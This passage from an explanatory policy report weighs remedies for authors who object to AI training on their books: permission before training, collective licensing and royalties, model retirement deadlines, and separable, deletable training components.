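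| A retirement date | The company stops offering the model by a known day | They leave out the book only if the company trains them from scratch without it |
| Separable training | No help if the company trained the model in the ordinary way | The company can delete the part that trained on the book |

Newton-Rex favours requiring permission before training. This gives authors the most control over future training and lets them negotiate a price before the company has used their work. A new rule would help with past training only if it applied retrospectively or confirmed that the law had always required permission.

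Payment is the easiest remedy to provide after training, because it requires no change to the model. The Authors Guild proposed an extended collective licence, under which a single organisation would license a whole class of works, including those by authors who never joined it. Authors who did not want the money could opt out and keep their right to sue. This opt-out would work fully even after training, because it affects a legal claim rather than the model's weights.

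A fair royalty is hard to set. Meta told the Office that it would be "incredibly small" because each work matters so little to a training set. The Anthropic settlement paid far more, roughly $3,000 per book, but it settled claims over pirated copies and did not put a value on training. A price based on one novel's effect on the model would be close to zero, while one based on publishers' licence fees could be much higher. The UK report describes an Indian proposal that would let developers train on any lawfully accessible work and pay royalties once they commercialise the system. Such a scheme, like damages, would pay authors but would not let them refuse the use of their work.

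A retirement date would limit the delay. If a rule had required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 within 18 months of the novelist's refusal in September 2022, the model would have been gone by March 2024, but it was still on sale that November. Businesses that had built software on it would have had to switch sooner, and a small developer might not be able to afford a replacement in time. A fixed lifetime for every model, announced at release, would be easier to plan for than a deadline triggered by each request. Neither approach would affect downloaded weights, and the company would still have to check its stored data for the novel before training the successor, or the novel would go into the next model.

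Separable training could shorten the wait to days, but only in future models. Late opt-outs could help a company decide which works to keep separate in those models. After receiving thousands of opt-outs, the company knows which authors object, and it could train a separate, deletable part of the next model on any similar works it still intends to use.
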